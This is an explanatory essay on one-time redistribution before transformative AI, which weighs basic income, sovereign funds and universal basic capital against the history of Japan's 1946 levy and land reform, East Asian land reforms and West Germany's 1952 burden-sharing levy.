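# One-time redistribution at the arrival of transformative AI: what past land reforms, restitution programmes and share handouts show

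## What a one-time redistribution is, and why some want one before AI pays out

A one-time redistribution is a transfer of assets or claims from one group of people to another that the government does not intend to repeat. Governments have made such transfers with farmland, buildings, savings and company shares. An income tax or a pension, by contrast, continues from year to year, and a parliament can raise or cut it as it learns who is struggling. A one-time transfer changes who owns what on a particular day, after which the new owners earn, save, sell or lose like anyone else.

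Older kinds of one-time redistribution include land reform, restitution and capital levies. Land reform is a state-run transfer of farmland from owners to tenants or landless people. Restitution means returning wrongly taken property to the people who lost it, or compensating them for it, so a claimant has to show a past injury and not just a present need. A capital levy is a one-off tax on the wealth people hold on a given date, called the valuation date. The government must decide separately who receives the money.

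Artificial intelligence has revived interest in one-time redistribution. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives, the owners of the companies and machines involved may receive an AI windfall, meaning very large profits or gains in company value. Some writers on AI policy therefore want to spread ownership early, while most people still have the political power to insist on it.

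### Five choices

Whoever designs a one-time transfer has to decide what the state will take, how it will compensate the owners, who qualifies for a payment, what form the payment will take, and whether recipients may sell what they receive.

The choice of which assets to take depends partly on how easily they can be measured. Land can't be moved, and surveyors can measure it. A private company's value can only be estimated until someone buys it, and owners who expect a levy can move money before the valuation date, so a levy works best when it is unexpected.

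How much wealth is redistributed depends on how much owners are compensated. If the government pays the full market price, owners only exchange one asset for another of equal value. If it pays half the price, or pays in bonds that then lose value to inflation, owners lose the difference and someone else gains it.

The eligibility roll is the official list of people entitled to receive a transfer, and officials usually close it on a fixed date. Strict entry rules exclude people with valid claims but inadequate documents, but loosening the rules invites false claims. In either case, officials, insiders or the already powerful can divert the programme's benefits to themselves, which is known as elite capture. Closing the roll also excludes everyone born after that date.

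Recipients may get land, cash, bonds, shares or a claim on a common fund, and whether they may sell matters about as much as what they get. A lock-up forbids recipients to sell what they received, or borrow against it, for a set period. It keeps poor families from selling an asset at a low price in a bad year, but it also keeps them from raising money from it when they need to.

### Cash, funds and shares

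Proposals for the AI era differ mostly over the form of payment. Universal basic income (UBI) means regular cash payments from the state to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends, as Alaska's does, or for public services, as Norway's does. Universal basic capital (UBC) means giving each person assets of their own, such as shares, that pay an income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the three by how much control of the capital each gives to citizens. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots good enough to take over most human work.)

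| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Private owners | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for politicians who also act as shareholders, wherever the firm operates |
| UBC | Each citizen | Vote their own shares and collect dividends without the state in between |

Philanthropy, in which owners give because other owners expect it of them, ranks below UBI on this scale. A deliberately extreme case ranks above UBC. In it, each citizen owns equipment with a built-in switch, so that people could shut down machines much as strikers withdraw labour. Trammell and Ho concede that control has more than one dimension. A democratically run fund that votes a large block of shares might give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered holdings would.

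Universal basic income is a yearly benefit and needs political support every year. A fund or a universal basic capital scheme can start from a single transfer and then run on its own dividends, so both suit a one-time redistribution. Trammell and Ho take seriously the case for handing out cash instead and letting people buy shares if they want them, but they note that many people might save too little or invest badly. They add that wide ownership may also protect other people, since a few enormously rich owners could otherwise dominate politics. Large funds can also invest in private companies that small savers cannot.

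Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the main proposals through one simple model. Production needs physical capital and it needs instructions for that capital, which come from human brains or from AI software. Once AI can supply all the instructions, human brainwork stops being scarce. So does the software, because it spreads to whatever hardware exists. What remains scarce is the hardware itself (computing power, robots and other machines), and its share of income heads towards 100%. If the state taxes capital income at a rate τ and hands out the proceeds equally, and foreigners own none of the capital, the spread of incomes relative to the average then approaches:

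variance of incomes = (1 − τ)² × variance of capital incomes

A 50% tax to fund a universal basic income (UBI) would cut the variance of income to a quarter, and so would giving all citizens equal slices of half the capital stock, known as universal basic capital (UBC). Growiec and colleagues still lean towards UBC because shareholdings grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas owners who pay for a UBI have reason to hide income, move it abroad and lobby for payments that lag behind. They add that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings, or the effect on inequality would collapse. But people who can never sell an asset have less control over it than the word "ownership" suggests.

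In the model, a tax on the use of AI software reduces inequality at first, but the effect fades because software's share of income shrinks. For the same reason, shares in the companies that write AI models could be the wrong asset to hand out, unless those companies also own the chips and robots.

### The argument for acting early

The economic half of the argument comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which revises the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 thesis that wealth keeps concentrating unless heavy taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. On this view, capital accumulation has tended to correct itself, and capital's share of income in developed countries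 has stayed between 20 and 40%.

If robots can do the work of people, additional machines stay useful without additional workers, returns on capital hold up, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Ownership is far more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75 and holdings of public company shares score above 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and the wealth of the poorer half is largely housing, which isn't used to build or run robots.

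After the transition, people can no longer catch up by earning wages. The rich also tend to save more and to earn better returns. Their returns are better partly because they can invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when the transition came, or to whichever of their heirs save the most.

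The political argument for acting early is about bargaining power. Employers compromise with workers because they need their labour, and governments listen to taxpayers largely because they need their revenue. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, expect both motives to weaken as AI takes over production. By the time voters see the need for large-scale redistribution, the owners of productive assets may be strong enough to refuse it. Huang and Manning would rather spread those assets, along with skills, beforehand, which they call predistribution.

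Taxes may also get harder to collect if AI raises the return on capital, because investors could then shift their capital to low-tax countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5% a year, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital. At a return of 100%, it takes a year. Shareholders do not face this problem, since they receive dividends wherever the company invests. This is probably the best reason to prefer early ownership to a later tax.

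Even so, Trammell and Patel want a continuing, progressive and worldwide tax on capital, not a one-time transfer. By their reasoning, a single transfer would not be enough. If everyone started with equal shares, people who saved more or invested better would soon pull ahead, and the others would have no wages to help them catch up.

### Replies

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that capital's share of income may rise a good deal but doubts that it will reach 100%. He sees two ways it could. Machines might become perfect substitutes for workers, leaving people with no comparative advantage in any task anywhere. Or workers might go on earning something while capital grows without limit, until wages are a negligible share of income. The second route requires that an additional machine always earn more than the return savers demand plus the value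 machines lose each year, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because each year's new chips sharply lower the price of the previous year's. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, new machines would have to earn more than 33% a year indefinitely. Otherwise capital's share stops rising below 100%, perhaps at 70 or 80%.

This weakens the argument that redistribution must happen now or never, but it weakens the general case for redistribution less. Workers who receive a fifth or a third of national income can still bargain by withholding their labour, and governments can still tax their wages. But a capital share of 70% would already move a very large amount of income to owners of capital.

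Albrecht also objects to a yearly tax on capital. If savers refuse to invest below a certain return, the tax makes them invest less, and workers end up with fewer machines and lower wages. In principle, a levy on existing wealth avoids this problem. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that an unexpected levy is better than a yearly tax on the normal return to capital, but they consider it impractical because a government cannot credibly promise never to repeat it. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effects as a wage tax plus a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at the rate t/(1 + t). A 25% consumption tax therefore works like a 20% wage tax plus a 20% levy on existing wealth, since old savings buy less from the day the tax starts.

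Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that voters who oppose wealth taxes while capitalism drives growth may be less generous towards immortal, unemployed plutocrats. On that view, keeping government democratic could matter more than winning a wealth tax in advance. The comparison with pensions is only partly reassuring, because workers who pay for pensions expect to be old one day, while the owners of an automated economy would have no similar reason to expect to be poor.

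*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that some bargains, like insurance, are possible only while nobody knows the outcome. In its example, two rival powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each cares about proportional gains, so that going from 1 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 10,000, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100. Agreeing beforehand to share equally would guarantee each about 5,000, but a power that has already pulled ahead has little reason to agree.

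But deciding too soon is risky, because people may give up claims whose value they do not yet understand, and in an economy without wages they cannot earn them back. Forethought suggests guardrails, such as a cap on how much of their eventual claim people can stake (say, 10%), or rules for voiding badly misjudged deals. Another is to have deals expire and be renegotiated, though whoever is stronger by then would get the better terms.

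A promise to share future profits is also weaker than an early transfer. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. Under their sample schedule, a company would donate 1% of each additional dollar of profit once its profits reached 0.1% of world output, rising to 50% once they passed 10% of world output. Huang and Manning object, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, that the money arrives only after power has concentrated. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, but a far larger company might ignore its commitment.

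### What an early share is worth

An example shows what redistributing early can and cannot achieve. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, which values later money less, the company is worth 100 today. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill would take half the shares of large AI companies, and half of this company's shares are worth 50.

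The government could instead wait and impose a 50% tax if the company succeeds. That tax raises 500 in one case out of ten, which is again worth 50 on average. The two policies differ only if the government might fail to collect. If it has a 40% chance of collecting, the tax is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = 20.

The gap of 30 comes entirely from the assumption that the tax has only a 40% chance of being paid. Citizens' shares are legal claims too, and a company able to defy a tax law might also dilute or void them. If the shares had a 70% chance of surviving, they would be worth 35, and their advantage over the tax would shrink to 15.

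At fair prices, then, an early transfer is not in itself a bargain. A government that buys half the shares for 50 gets shares worth 50. One that takes them without payment moves 50 from the owners to the public, the same amount a reliable tax would have moved. Someone who puts the chance of success at 20% will value those shares at 100 and consider the purchase a bargain, but buying on that estimate means betting public money against the market. In nine cases out of ten, the recipients end up with worthless shares.

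Redistributing early gives the public security, but it means acting before anyone knows who will lose or how large the gains will be. Evidence from late 2026 leaves both questions open. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend implied, which may reflect AI slowing hiring. Yet days later, in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) reported that finance and professional services had led a jump in vacancies.

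Korinek and Lockwood point out that paying in shares helps when the size of AI's gains is uncertain, because shares return little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy. But paying in shares doesn't identify who will lose from AI. Giving every citizen the same holding avoids having to guess, but many people who lose nothing would receive shares, and those who lose everything would receive no more than anyone else.

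## Japan's capital levy and land reform, 1946–1950

Japan carried out two one-time redistributions between 1946 and 1950. A wealth tax took about a third of the property of the richest 3% of households. A land reform made landlords sell most of their rented farmland to the state, which resold it to the tenants who farmed it. Japan had surrendered in August 1945, and until 1952 its ministries worked under an Allied occupation headquarters led at first by the American general Douglas MacArthur.

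### The capital levy

The levy began as a plan to get rid of war debt. Sekino (2020), in *戦争財政の後始末*, a history of how Japan settled its war finances, puts the state's obligations after the surrender at about 200 billion yen, including bonds and the compensation it had promised to arms makers, insurers and others. In November 1945 the finance ministry valued everything the Japanese people owned at 400 to 500 billion yen. It estimated that 150 to 200 billion of this was not backed by real assets, because it consisted of claims on a government that had already spent the money on the war.

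The ministry proposed to raise 92 billion yen to pay off bonds, through a one-off levy on people and companies and a tax of up to 100% on wealth gained during the war. It argued in its cabinet briefing that if people thought of the whole nation as having died in battle, nobody would object to giving up a fifth or a quarter of its property. During 1946 the occupation headquarters dropped the tax on wartime gains and the levy on companies, leaving only the levy on individuals. It also had the government cancel the war compensation by taxing it at 100%.

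The Capital Levy Law (*財産税法*, 1946) taxed wealth as it stood on 3 March 1946, eight months before the law was enacted. Relatives living together were taxed on their combined wealth, and a household with 100,000 yen or less after debts paid nothing. Above that, the rate rose in steps from 25% on the first 10,000 yen to 90% on anything over 15 million. A household with exactly one million yen owed 541,000. Sekino's figures for the tax years 1946 and 1947 show who paid.

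| Household's taxable wealth (yen) | Households | Average share taken | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 150,000 | 210,436 | 5% | 3% |
| 150,000 to 1.5 million | 251,959 | 34% | 65% |
| 1.5 million to 15 million | 4,336 | 68% | 20% |
| Over 15 million | 47 | 89% | 11% |

*Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005* (Moriguchi and Saez, 2010) reports that the levy reached about 13% of households, but the official count is 466,778, just over 3% of the 14.4 million households in the ministry's estimates. The sources agree about the richest households. The paper reports that the top 5,000 lost more than 70% of their property, and the 4,383 households in the last two rows of the table lost 74%. Even so, well-off households below the very richest paid about two-thirds of the money.

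### Hiding assets, and paying late

Newspapers reported on 9 November 1945 that a levy and a new currency were coming. People withdrew savings and bought goods, and bank deposits fell by 2.9 billion yen in December alone. To limit avoidance, the government counted gifts made after 15 November 1945 as the giver's property, along with the discount on anything sold unreasonably cheaply and any trusts or insurance policies that an owner had transferred to someone else for nothing. In February 1946, two weeks before the valuation date, it froze bank accounts and made everyone pay their old banknotes into them, which exposed hoards of cash. The freeze was partly a measure against inflation, but officials also wanted a record of who owned what.

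Goods were harder to tax at their real value. Assessors used the official ceiling price where one existed, and in February 1946 free-market prices in Tokyo were about 37 times the official ones. Anyone who had turned savings into black-market goods in time therefore owed tax on a small fraction of what the goods would sell for. *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad, 1948) describes a landowner who paid the whole levy on his property by selling three clocks on the black market.

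Delay weakened the levy even more. Households owed a sum fixed in the yen of March 1946, and most paid in late 1946 or in 1947. Wholesale prices nearly doubled between March and December 1946 and had almost tripled by June 1947. The household with a million yen owed a nominal 54% of its wealth. If its property consisted of goods or machinery whose price kept pace with inflation, the bill took only 29% of its wealth when paid in December 1946, or 20% when paid the following June. Maeo Shigesaburō, who ran a section of the tax bureau at the time, said in 1952 that the levy had come so late that it had almost no meaning. That goes too far, because inflation did not shrink the bill relative to wealth for people whose property was in frozen accounts or in land with a frozen price.

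Sekino also reports an older criticism that the levy redistributed wealth among the rich. Landlords and aristocrats lost heavily, while owners of banks and factories could use inflation to protect themselves. Small owners had to sell property to pay their bills, and richer buyers could pick it up at low prices.

The levy had raised 41.2 billion yen by 1951, of which 11.5 billion came in kind, as bank deposits, timber, company shares, bonds and land. Most of the proceeds went into the ordinary budget, and hardly any paid off the war debt. In the 1946 financial year, transfers from the special account for the levy and the tax on war compensation supplied about a quarter of the budget's revenue, and the largest item of spending was the cost of the occupation. Inflation eroded the war debt instead. Government bonds fell from 144% of national output in the 1944 financial year to 12% in 1949, and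 savers, whose banks held many of those bonds, bore much of the loss. The levy therefore took a great deal from the richest households but transferred few assets directly to anyone else, with the main exception of farmland. Landowners surrendered 278,315 *chō* to the state in place of cash (a *chō* is 2.45 acres, or about one hectare), and the state added it to the land it was selling to tenants.

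### Which land had to change hands

In 1941 tenants cultivated 46% of Japan's farmland. According to Grad, two-thirds of farm households rented some land in April 1946, and 29% owned almost none of what they farmed. Before the war, rent on rice land took nearly half of an average crop. Landlords could legally evict tenants at will, although custom restrained them. Most tenants rented small plots from several landlords, and showing disrespect to one offended them all.

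The Land Reform Law of October 1946 required absentee landlords to sell all their farmland to the government. Landlords who lived in the village could go on renting out land up to a limit that averaged one *chō* and ranged from 0.6 in Hiroshima to four on the northern island of Hokkaido. People who farmed their own land could keep three *chō* on average, or more if the family could work it without hired labour or if splitting it would make it less productive.

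The residence test was strict. A Mr. Ambe, who owned 40 *chō* around the town of Fukaya, could keep one *chō* within the town limits but lost all his land in the surrounding villages, though one of those villages was closer to his house than some of his land in the town. A poor farmer who took a job in the city and rented his small plot to a neighbour also became an absentee landlord and lost it. Forests and wasteland, which covered more than three times the area of all rented farmland, mostly stayed with their owners.

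The right to buy went first to the tenant already farming the plot, so hardly anyone had to apply or prove need. This kept the list of eligible buyers simple but gave nothing to people who had no tenancy. Tenants paid 757.60 yen per *tan* of rice land (a tenth of a *chō*), either at once or over 30 years at 3.2% interest. By 1948, one year's harvest from a single *tan*, valued at the official price of rice, was worth roughly the purchase price of five *tan*. About 70% of the early buyers paid in full. Later buyers tended to choose instalments, perhaps because they had seen inflation reduce the real value of debts.

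### One landlord's compensation

Landlords received the same 757.60 yen per *tan*, plus a subsidy that brought the price to 978.33 yen on the first three *chō*. The government could pay them in bonds redeemable over as long as 30 years. Suppose a landlord living in the village had rented out ten *chō* of rice land. He kept one and sold nine, or 90 *tan*:

30 × 978.33 + 60 × 757.60 = 74,806 yen

In 1937 the same nine *chō* would have sold for about 54,000 yen, so he had made a nominal profit. Sekino's wholesale price index shows what the bonds could buy, excluding interest, if he held them.

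| Date | Wholesale prices (1934–36 = 1) | Value of 74,806 yen in 1934–36 yen |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | 22.5 | 3,326 |
| December 1947 | 83.9 | 892 |
| December 1948 | 187.2 | 400 |
| December 1949 | 218.9 | 342 |

The loss can also be measured in rice. The pre-war price of the land would have bought about 1,740 *koku* (a *koku* is roughly 180 litres). At the official price in 1948, the compensation bought 43 *koku*. The landlord's tenants on those nine *chō* would have paid him about 94 *koku* a year in rent before the war, so the compensation was worth less than six months' rent. At black-market prices in the village, it was worth about nine *koku*.

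Nobody seems to have planned confiscation on this scale. The government had frozen land prices, along with most other prices, in September 1939, so the 1939 price was the only legal one when officials needed a figure. Recognising the black-market price would have undermined price controls. Bonds payable in rice would have protected landlords, but the reformers wanted to abolish payment in kind, which they thought medieval. Grad adds that members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, paid little attention to the price because they expected the reform to fail, as earlier ones had. The occupation's experts understood what the price would mean for landlords and did not want to rescue them.

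### Land committees, evictions and front men

Local land committees decided which plots the government would buy and who would get them. Tenants elected five members of each committee, landlords three and owner-farmers two, and three more seats were for "learned and experienced persons". The first draft of the reform had given tenants, landlords and owner-farmers five seats each. Owners and tenants could appeal to prefectural committees, and in some cases to the courts.

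Grad thought the committees still gave landlords too much influence. He saw no reason for a group the reform was meant to abolish to have a permanent say in who received its land. The occupation headquarters pressed for members to be paid, but they were not, so poor farmers often declined to serve. He had no doubt that secret gifts influenced some who did. But the reserved seats brought together people who knew each plot and had opposing interests in it. Officials in Tokyo could not have checked the history of millions of scattered fields.

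Landlords had nearly a year's warning between the first bill and the final law. They could evict their tenants and start farming, set up their children on separate farms, or sell through front men at black-market prices. The agriculture ministry estimated that landlords demanded land back from tenants in 250,000 cases between August 1945 and June 1946. The law therefore required committees to base their decisions on the situation on 23 November 1945, the day newspapers reported the cabinet's decision to introduce land reform.

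In Grad's example of how this should have worked, a landlord evicts his tenants from ten *chō*, sells four, gives three to his son and farms three himself. The committee leaves him one *chō* and returns nine to the tenants of November 1945. In practice, much depended on the committee. A landowner in Tokyo secretly sold land in the village of Nakaze at more than ten times the official price and kept two *chō*, which he farmed with hired labourers. The committee did nothing, and the evicted tenants took their case to American military officials. The maximum fine for breaking the law was 500 yen, which by 1948 was a few days' wages for a labourer.

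From the autumn of 1947 landlords also formed unions. When one governor dissolved the union in his prefecture, its members started another under a new name. Other landlords sued, arguing that the new constitution allowed the state to take property only for public use and with just compensation. Grad supported the reform but thought the landlords' objection to the price had some merit. The Supreme Court upheld the compensation in 1953.

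The reformers restricted the buyers too. Nobody could transfer farmland without official approval, and the three-*chō* ceiling stopped anyone from collecting their neighbours' plots and working them with hired hands. If a buyer stopped farming, the government could buy the land back. The Agricultural Land Act of 1952 made the approval requirement and the ceiling lasting features of Japanese law. These rules were a strict form of lock-up that made it much harder for former tenants to lose their farms to moneylenders, but also prevented them from freely selling or renting out the land.

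### Why landlords could not stop it

Japanese officials drafted the land reform bill. Wada Hiroo directed the work at the agriculture ministry, and the cabinet approved the bill on 22 November 1945, more than two weeks before the occupation headquarters formally ordered a land reform. The officials were continuing wartime policy. The government had begun moving farmland from landlords to tenants in 1938, and had then controlled rents and land prices to increase food production. By the end of 1945 it was paying growers 300 yen for a *koku* of rice and landlords 55. The nationalist wartime government had already removed most of the profit from being a landlord, and landlords had found it hard to object while the country was at war.

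Without pressure from the occupation, Japanese politicians would have passed a much weaker land reform. The cabinet raised the amount a resident landlord could keep from three *chō* to five, which cut the land for sale from 1.5 million *chō* to 0.95 million. The limit applied to each person rather than each family, so relatives could split an estate between them. The two largest parties still found the bill too radical. The occupation headquarters rejected the resulting law, then a second plan in March 1946, and gave the ministry a list of changes in May. The Diet passed the final version in October after learning that the occupation wanted it.

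American officials supported land reform because they believed that landlord rule in the villages had helped to keep Japan undemocratic, and because they worried that poor tenants would turn to communism. Two years after the Communist victory in China, Williamson (1951), writing from the occupation's Natural Resources Section, observed in *Land Reform in Japan* that people discussing Asia's troubles usually ended by calling land reform one of the most pressing needs.

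Proposals to spread AI wealth early rely on voters using their power before owners become too strong. Japan's landlords were already strong, and many sat in the Diet. They lost because military defeat had placed the Diet under an occupation authority that did not depend on their support. In April 1948, Grad feared that the reform would stall if the occupation ended too soon. By March of that year, the government had acquired 1.62 million *chō* but sold only 281,000 *chō* to tenants, partly because officials were also trying to consolidate scattered plots.

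### What lasted

The state bought 1.74 million hectares in total under the land reform, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. Moriguchi and Saez report that the share of farmland under tenancy fell from 46% in 1941 to 9% in 1955.

The share of Japan's income going to the top 1% of adults fell from 20% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945, before the occupation reforms. Wartime limits on dividends, rents and bonuses caused much of the fall, and inflation and bombing added to it. The reforms then had almost no effect on top incomes, but they greatly reduced the wealth of the very rich. The average estate among the top 0.01% of people who died was 140 times smaller in 1949 than in 1936. After adjusting for prices, it was still smaller in 2005 than in 1936, although output per person had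 grown tenfold.

Moriguchi and Saez think the reforms mattered because they stopped the old fortunes from being rebuilt. From 1950 Japan kept the top rate of income tax at 60–75% for almost four decades and taxed the largest inheritances at more than 70%. Other changes helped, such as banks and affiliated firms holding more company shares and accepting low dividends, so nobody can say how much the taxes achieved alone. The result still fits Trammell and Patel's view that a one-time transfer needs to be followed by a continuing tax.

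### Did output rise?

The usual claim is that tenants who became owners worked harder and invested more, contributing to Japan's rapid agricultural growth. In *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan*, Kawano argues, using evidence from 1951 to 1954, that the reform increased farmers' consumption, which enlarged the home market for industry, and that ownership encouraged them to make long-term investments in their land.

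Ramseyer (2015), in *The Fable of Land Reform*, calls the claim that the reform raised productivity a tale that people repeat because they wish it were true. An earlier version of the paper reports that productivity grew slowest in the areas where the most land changed hands. Ramseyer argues that the reform cut off a source of credit by restricting leases. A farmer without savings can rent a field instead of borrowing money to buy one, so a lease serves as a form of credit. Local landlords, unlike distant banks, know which farmers are reliable, and they need no legal claim on a tenant's property because they still own the field.

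The comparison between areas may mislead, because the places with the most land to transfer had the most tenancy beforehand and may have differed in other ways that slowed their growth. But Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, also attributes agricultural growth to causes other than the reform, possibly better technical knowledge and the return of fertiliser after wartime shortages. He finds that the small farms of pre-war Japan survived the reform. Under wartime pricing, tenants were already keeping far more of the value of their crops by 1945 than they had in the 1930s, so becoming owners probably changed their incentives less than a comparison with pre-war rents would suggest.

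Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that the reform led farmers to use more machines once cheap ones became available and to rely less on family labour. Kitamura also finds that more of their children moved to the cities and that income from farming rose. Income could have risen even if Ramseyer is right about productivity, because a family can earn more from a farm that needs fewer workers. The gains to former tenants are much better established than any gain in total output.

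### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's Nationalist government, which had lost mainland China to the Communists, reformed land in three phases. It capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop in 1949, began selling public land, much of it formerly Japanese-owned, in 1951, and made private landlords sell their holdings above about three hectares in 1953. Landlords received 70% of the price in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes, which gave them the protection against inflation that Japan's landlords had lacked, and 30% in shares of four state companies. Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026), a blog essay, argues that officials chose this compensation deliberately to weaken the landlords' ability to resist, since the value of the shares depended on economic policies the landlords no longer controlled. The shares also gave landlords at least some stake in the industry that was replacing farming.

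Historians have generally credited Taiwan's land reform with raising yields, especially of rice, and some also credit it with spreading industry into the countryside. Kim and Wang object that this view does not separate the sale of public land from the break-up of private estates. Their doubts are mainly about the third phase, which broke up the estates. It may have created farms too small to support a family, and so pushed workers, particularly poorer ones, out of agriculture. The share of women working in manufacturing rose. If Kim and Wang are right, the break-up of the estates may have helped Taiwan to industrialise partly because the new farms were too small to live on.

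South Korea's 1950 reform also limited holdings to about three hectares. The government promised landlords one and a half times the value of a year's crop, paid over five years, but inflation set off by the Korean War destroyed much of the value of these payments. Many accounts say that families who no longer paid rent could afford to send their children to school, and that this helped prepare the country for industry. Kim and Lee (2025), who study the reform's effects on farm productivity and education, note that evidence on how land reform affects schooling is still scarce.

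## West Germany's Equalisation of Burdens law, 1952

West Germany's Equalisation of Burdens law (*Lastenausgleichsgesetz*), adopted in August 1952, imposed a 50% levy on the net wealth that households and companies had owned on 21 June 1948, the date of the currency reform. Owners had until 1979 to pay, and the proceeds went to people who had lost property through bombing, expulsion or the currency reform. An elected parliament passed the law after the occupiers had delayed such a levy, whereas Japan's capital levy had depended on an occupying army.

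### Who had lost what

By 1950, West Germany had taken in about eight million Germans from the lost eastern territories and from German settlements elsewhere in Eastern Europe. Most arrived with almost nothing. Another million had come from the Soviet zone. In the west, air raids had destroyed property worth about 17% of private wealth, nearly all of it in towns.

The currency reform added a third group, savers. It replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark (DM) and cut most savings to about a tenth of their face value. Someone with 10,000 marks in the bank was left with about 1,000, while a neighbour who had put the same sum into a house still had the house. People harmed by the bombing, the expulsions or the reform made up well over a third of the population, according to UNC Press, publisher of the historian Michael Hughes's 1999 book on the law. They demanded compensation from those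 whose property had survived.

German politicians wanted to settle the equalisation of burdens together with the currency reform. The American, British and French military governments refused because they feared it would endanger the reform. Hauser (2011), in *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche*, a study of the 1952 law and of the transfers after German reunification, reports that the occupiers would not even allow the phrase "equalisation of burdens" in the emergency law of 1949. That law charged owners 3% of their taxable wealth a year, or 2% on most homes, and raised DM 4.1 billion in three years. The money paid for aid according to need, not compensation for lost property.

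The government also taxed the windfalls that the reform had created. Lenders could now collect only a tenth of an old mortgage, and borrowers owed the other nine tenths to the state. Someone with a mortgage of 20,000 Reichsmarks owed DM 2,000 to the bank and DM 18,000 to the state. Officials could measure the borrowers' gain exactly because the state had caused it and every mortgage was documented. Companies that had hoarded goods until they could sell them for the new money paid up to 15% of the value of their surplus stock.

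### The terms of the levy

The 1952 levy taxed wealth at a single rate of 50%, according to *DIE LINKE Capital Levy* (Bach 2020), a study commissioned by Germany's Left party. People with up to DM 25,000 of taxable wealth could deduct an allowance of DM 5,000, about 1.3 times average annual earnings. Above DM 25,000, the allowance shrank by DM 100 for every DM 200 of additional wealth, reaching zero at DM 35,000. Companies paid a separate levy, so shareholders counted their shares at half their value.

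Assessors valued land and buildings at their official 1935 tax value, not their 1948 worth, counting one old mark as one new one and subtracting war damage. This was quick and left owners little room to argue, since almost every property already had a tax value. But Hauser notes that these values were usually too low. The law exempted up to DM 150,000 of financial assets because savers had already lost most of their money.

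In *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018*, Albers, Bartels and Schularick (2022) cite an estimate that about 1.5 million households and companies paid. They calculate that the post-war levies together amounted to about 10% of private wealth, far below the 50% rate. The low valuations, exemptions and deductions for war damage probably explain much of the gap.

### A house owner's bill

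Suppose a man owned a house with a 1935 tax value of 40,000 marks, no mortgage and no bomb damage. His wealth was too high for an allowance. The quarterly instalment on real property was 1.1% of the levy, a rate that appears in a 1960 decision of the Federal Fiscal Court published by Haufe. Leaving aside what he had already paid under the emergency law:

levy = 50% × 40,000 = DM 20,000

quarterly instalment = 1.1% × 20,000 = DM 220

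yearly payment = 4 × 220 = DM 880

The yearly payment was 2.2% of the assessed value of the house. If he rented it out for DM 2,000 a year after costs, the levy took 44% of his rent, a heavy tax but one that did not force him to sell. Albers and colleagues make the same point about the levy as a whole. Yearly payments were 4% to 6% of the original debt, depending on the type of asset, so owners could pay out of the returns on their wealth and keep the wealth itself.

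Paying in instalments also made the levy cheaper. From 1952 to 1979 the owner paid DM 23,760, only a little more than the original debt, so he was in effect borrowing from the state at a very low interest rate. If he could earn 6% on his money elsewhere, paying DM 880 a year for 27 years cost him about as much as paying DM 11,600 at the start, which is 29% of the assessed value of the house rather than 50%.

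Then the economy grew. The payments were fixed in marks, while the average earnings recorded by the state pension system rose sevenfold.

| Year | Average annual earnings (DM) | The owner's DM 880 as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 3,852 | 23% |
| 1960 | 6,101 | 14% |
| 1970 | 13,343 | 7% |
| 1979 | 27,685 | 3% |

Prices roughly doubled over the same period, so real wage growth lightened the burden more than inflation did. Bach (2011), in *Lastenausgleich aus heutiger Sicht*, describes the same decline for the economy as a whole. The levies weighed heavily in the 1950s and much less in later decades.

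The 1952 levy was payable over 30 years, which required a stable currency. Germany had introduced a capital levy in 1919 with rates of up to 65% and the same payment period. Inflation made the instalments worthless within a few years, and from 1923 the government replaced that levy with a yearly wealth tax. The 1952 levy succeeded largely because the Deutsche Mark held its value.

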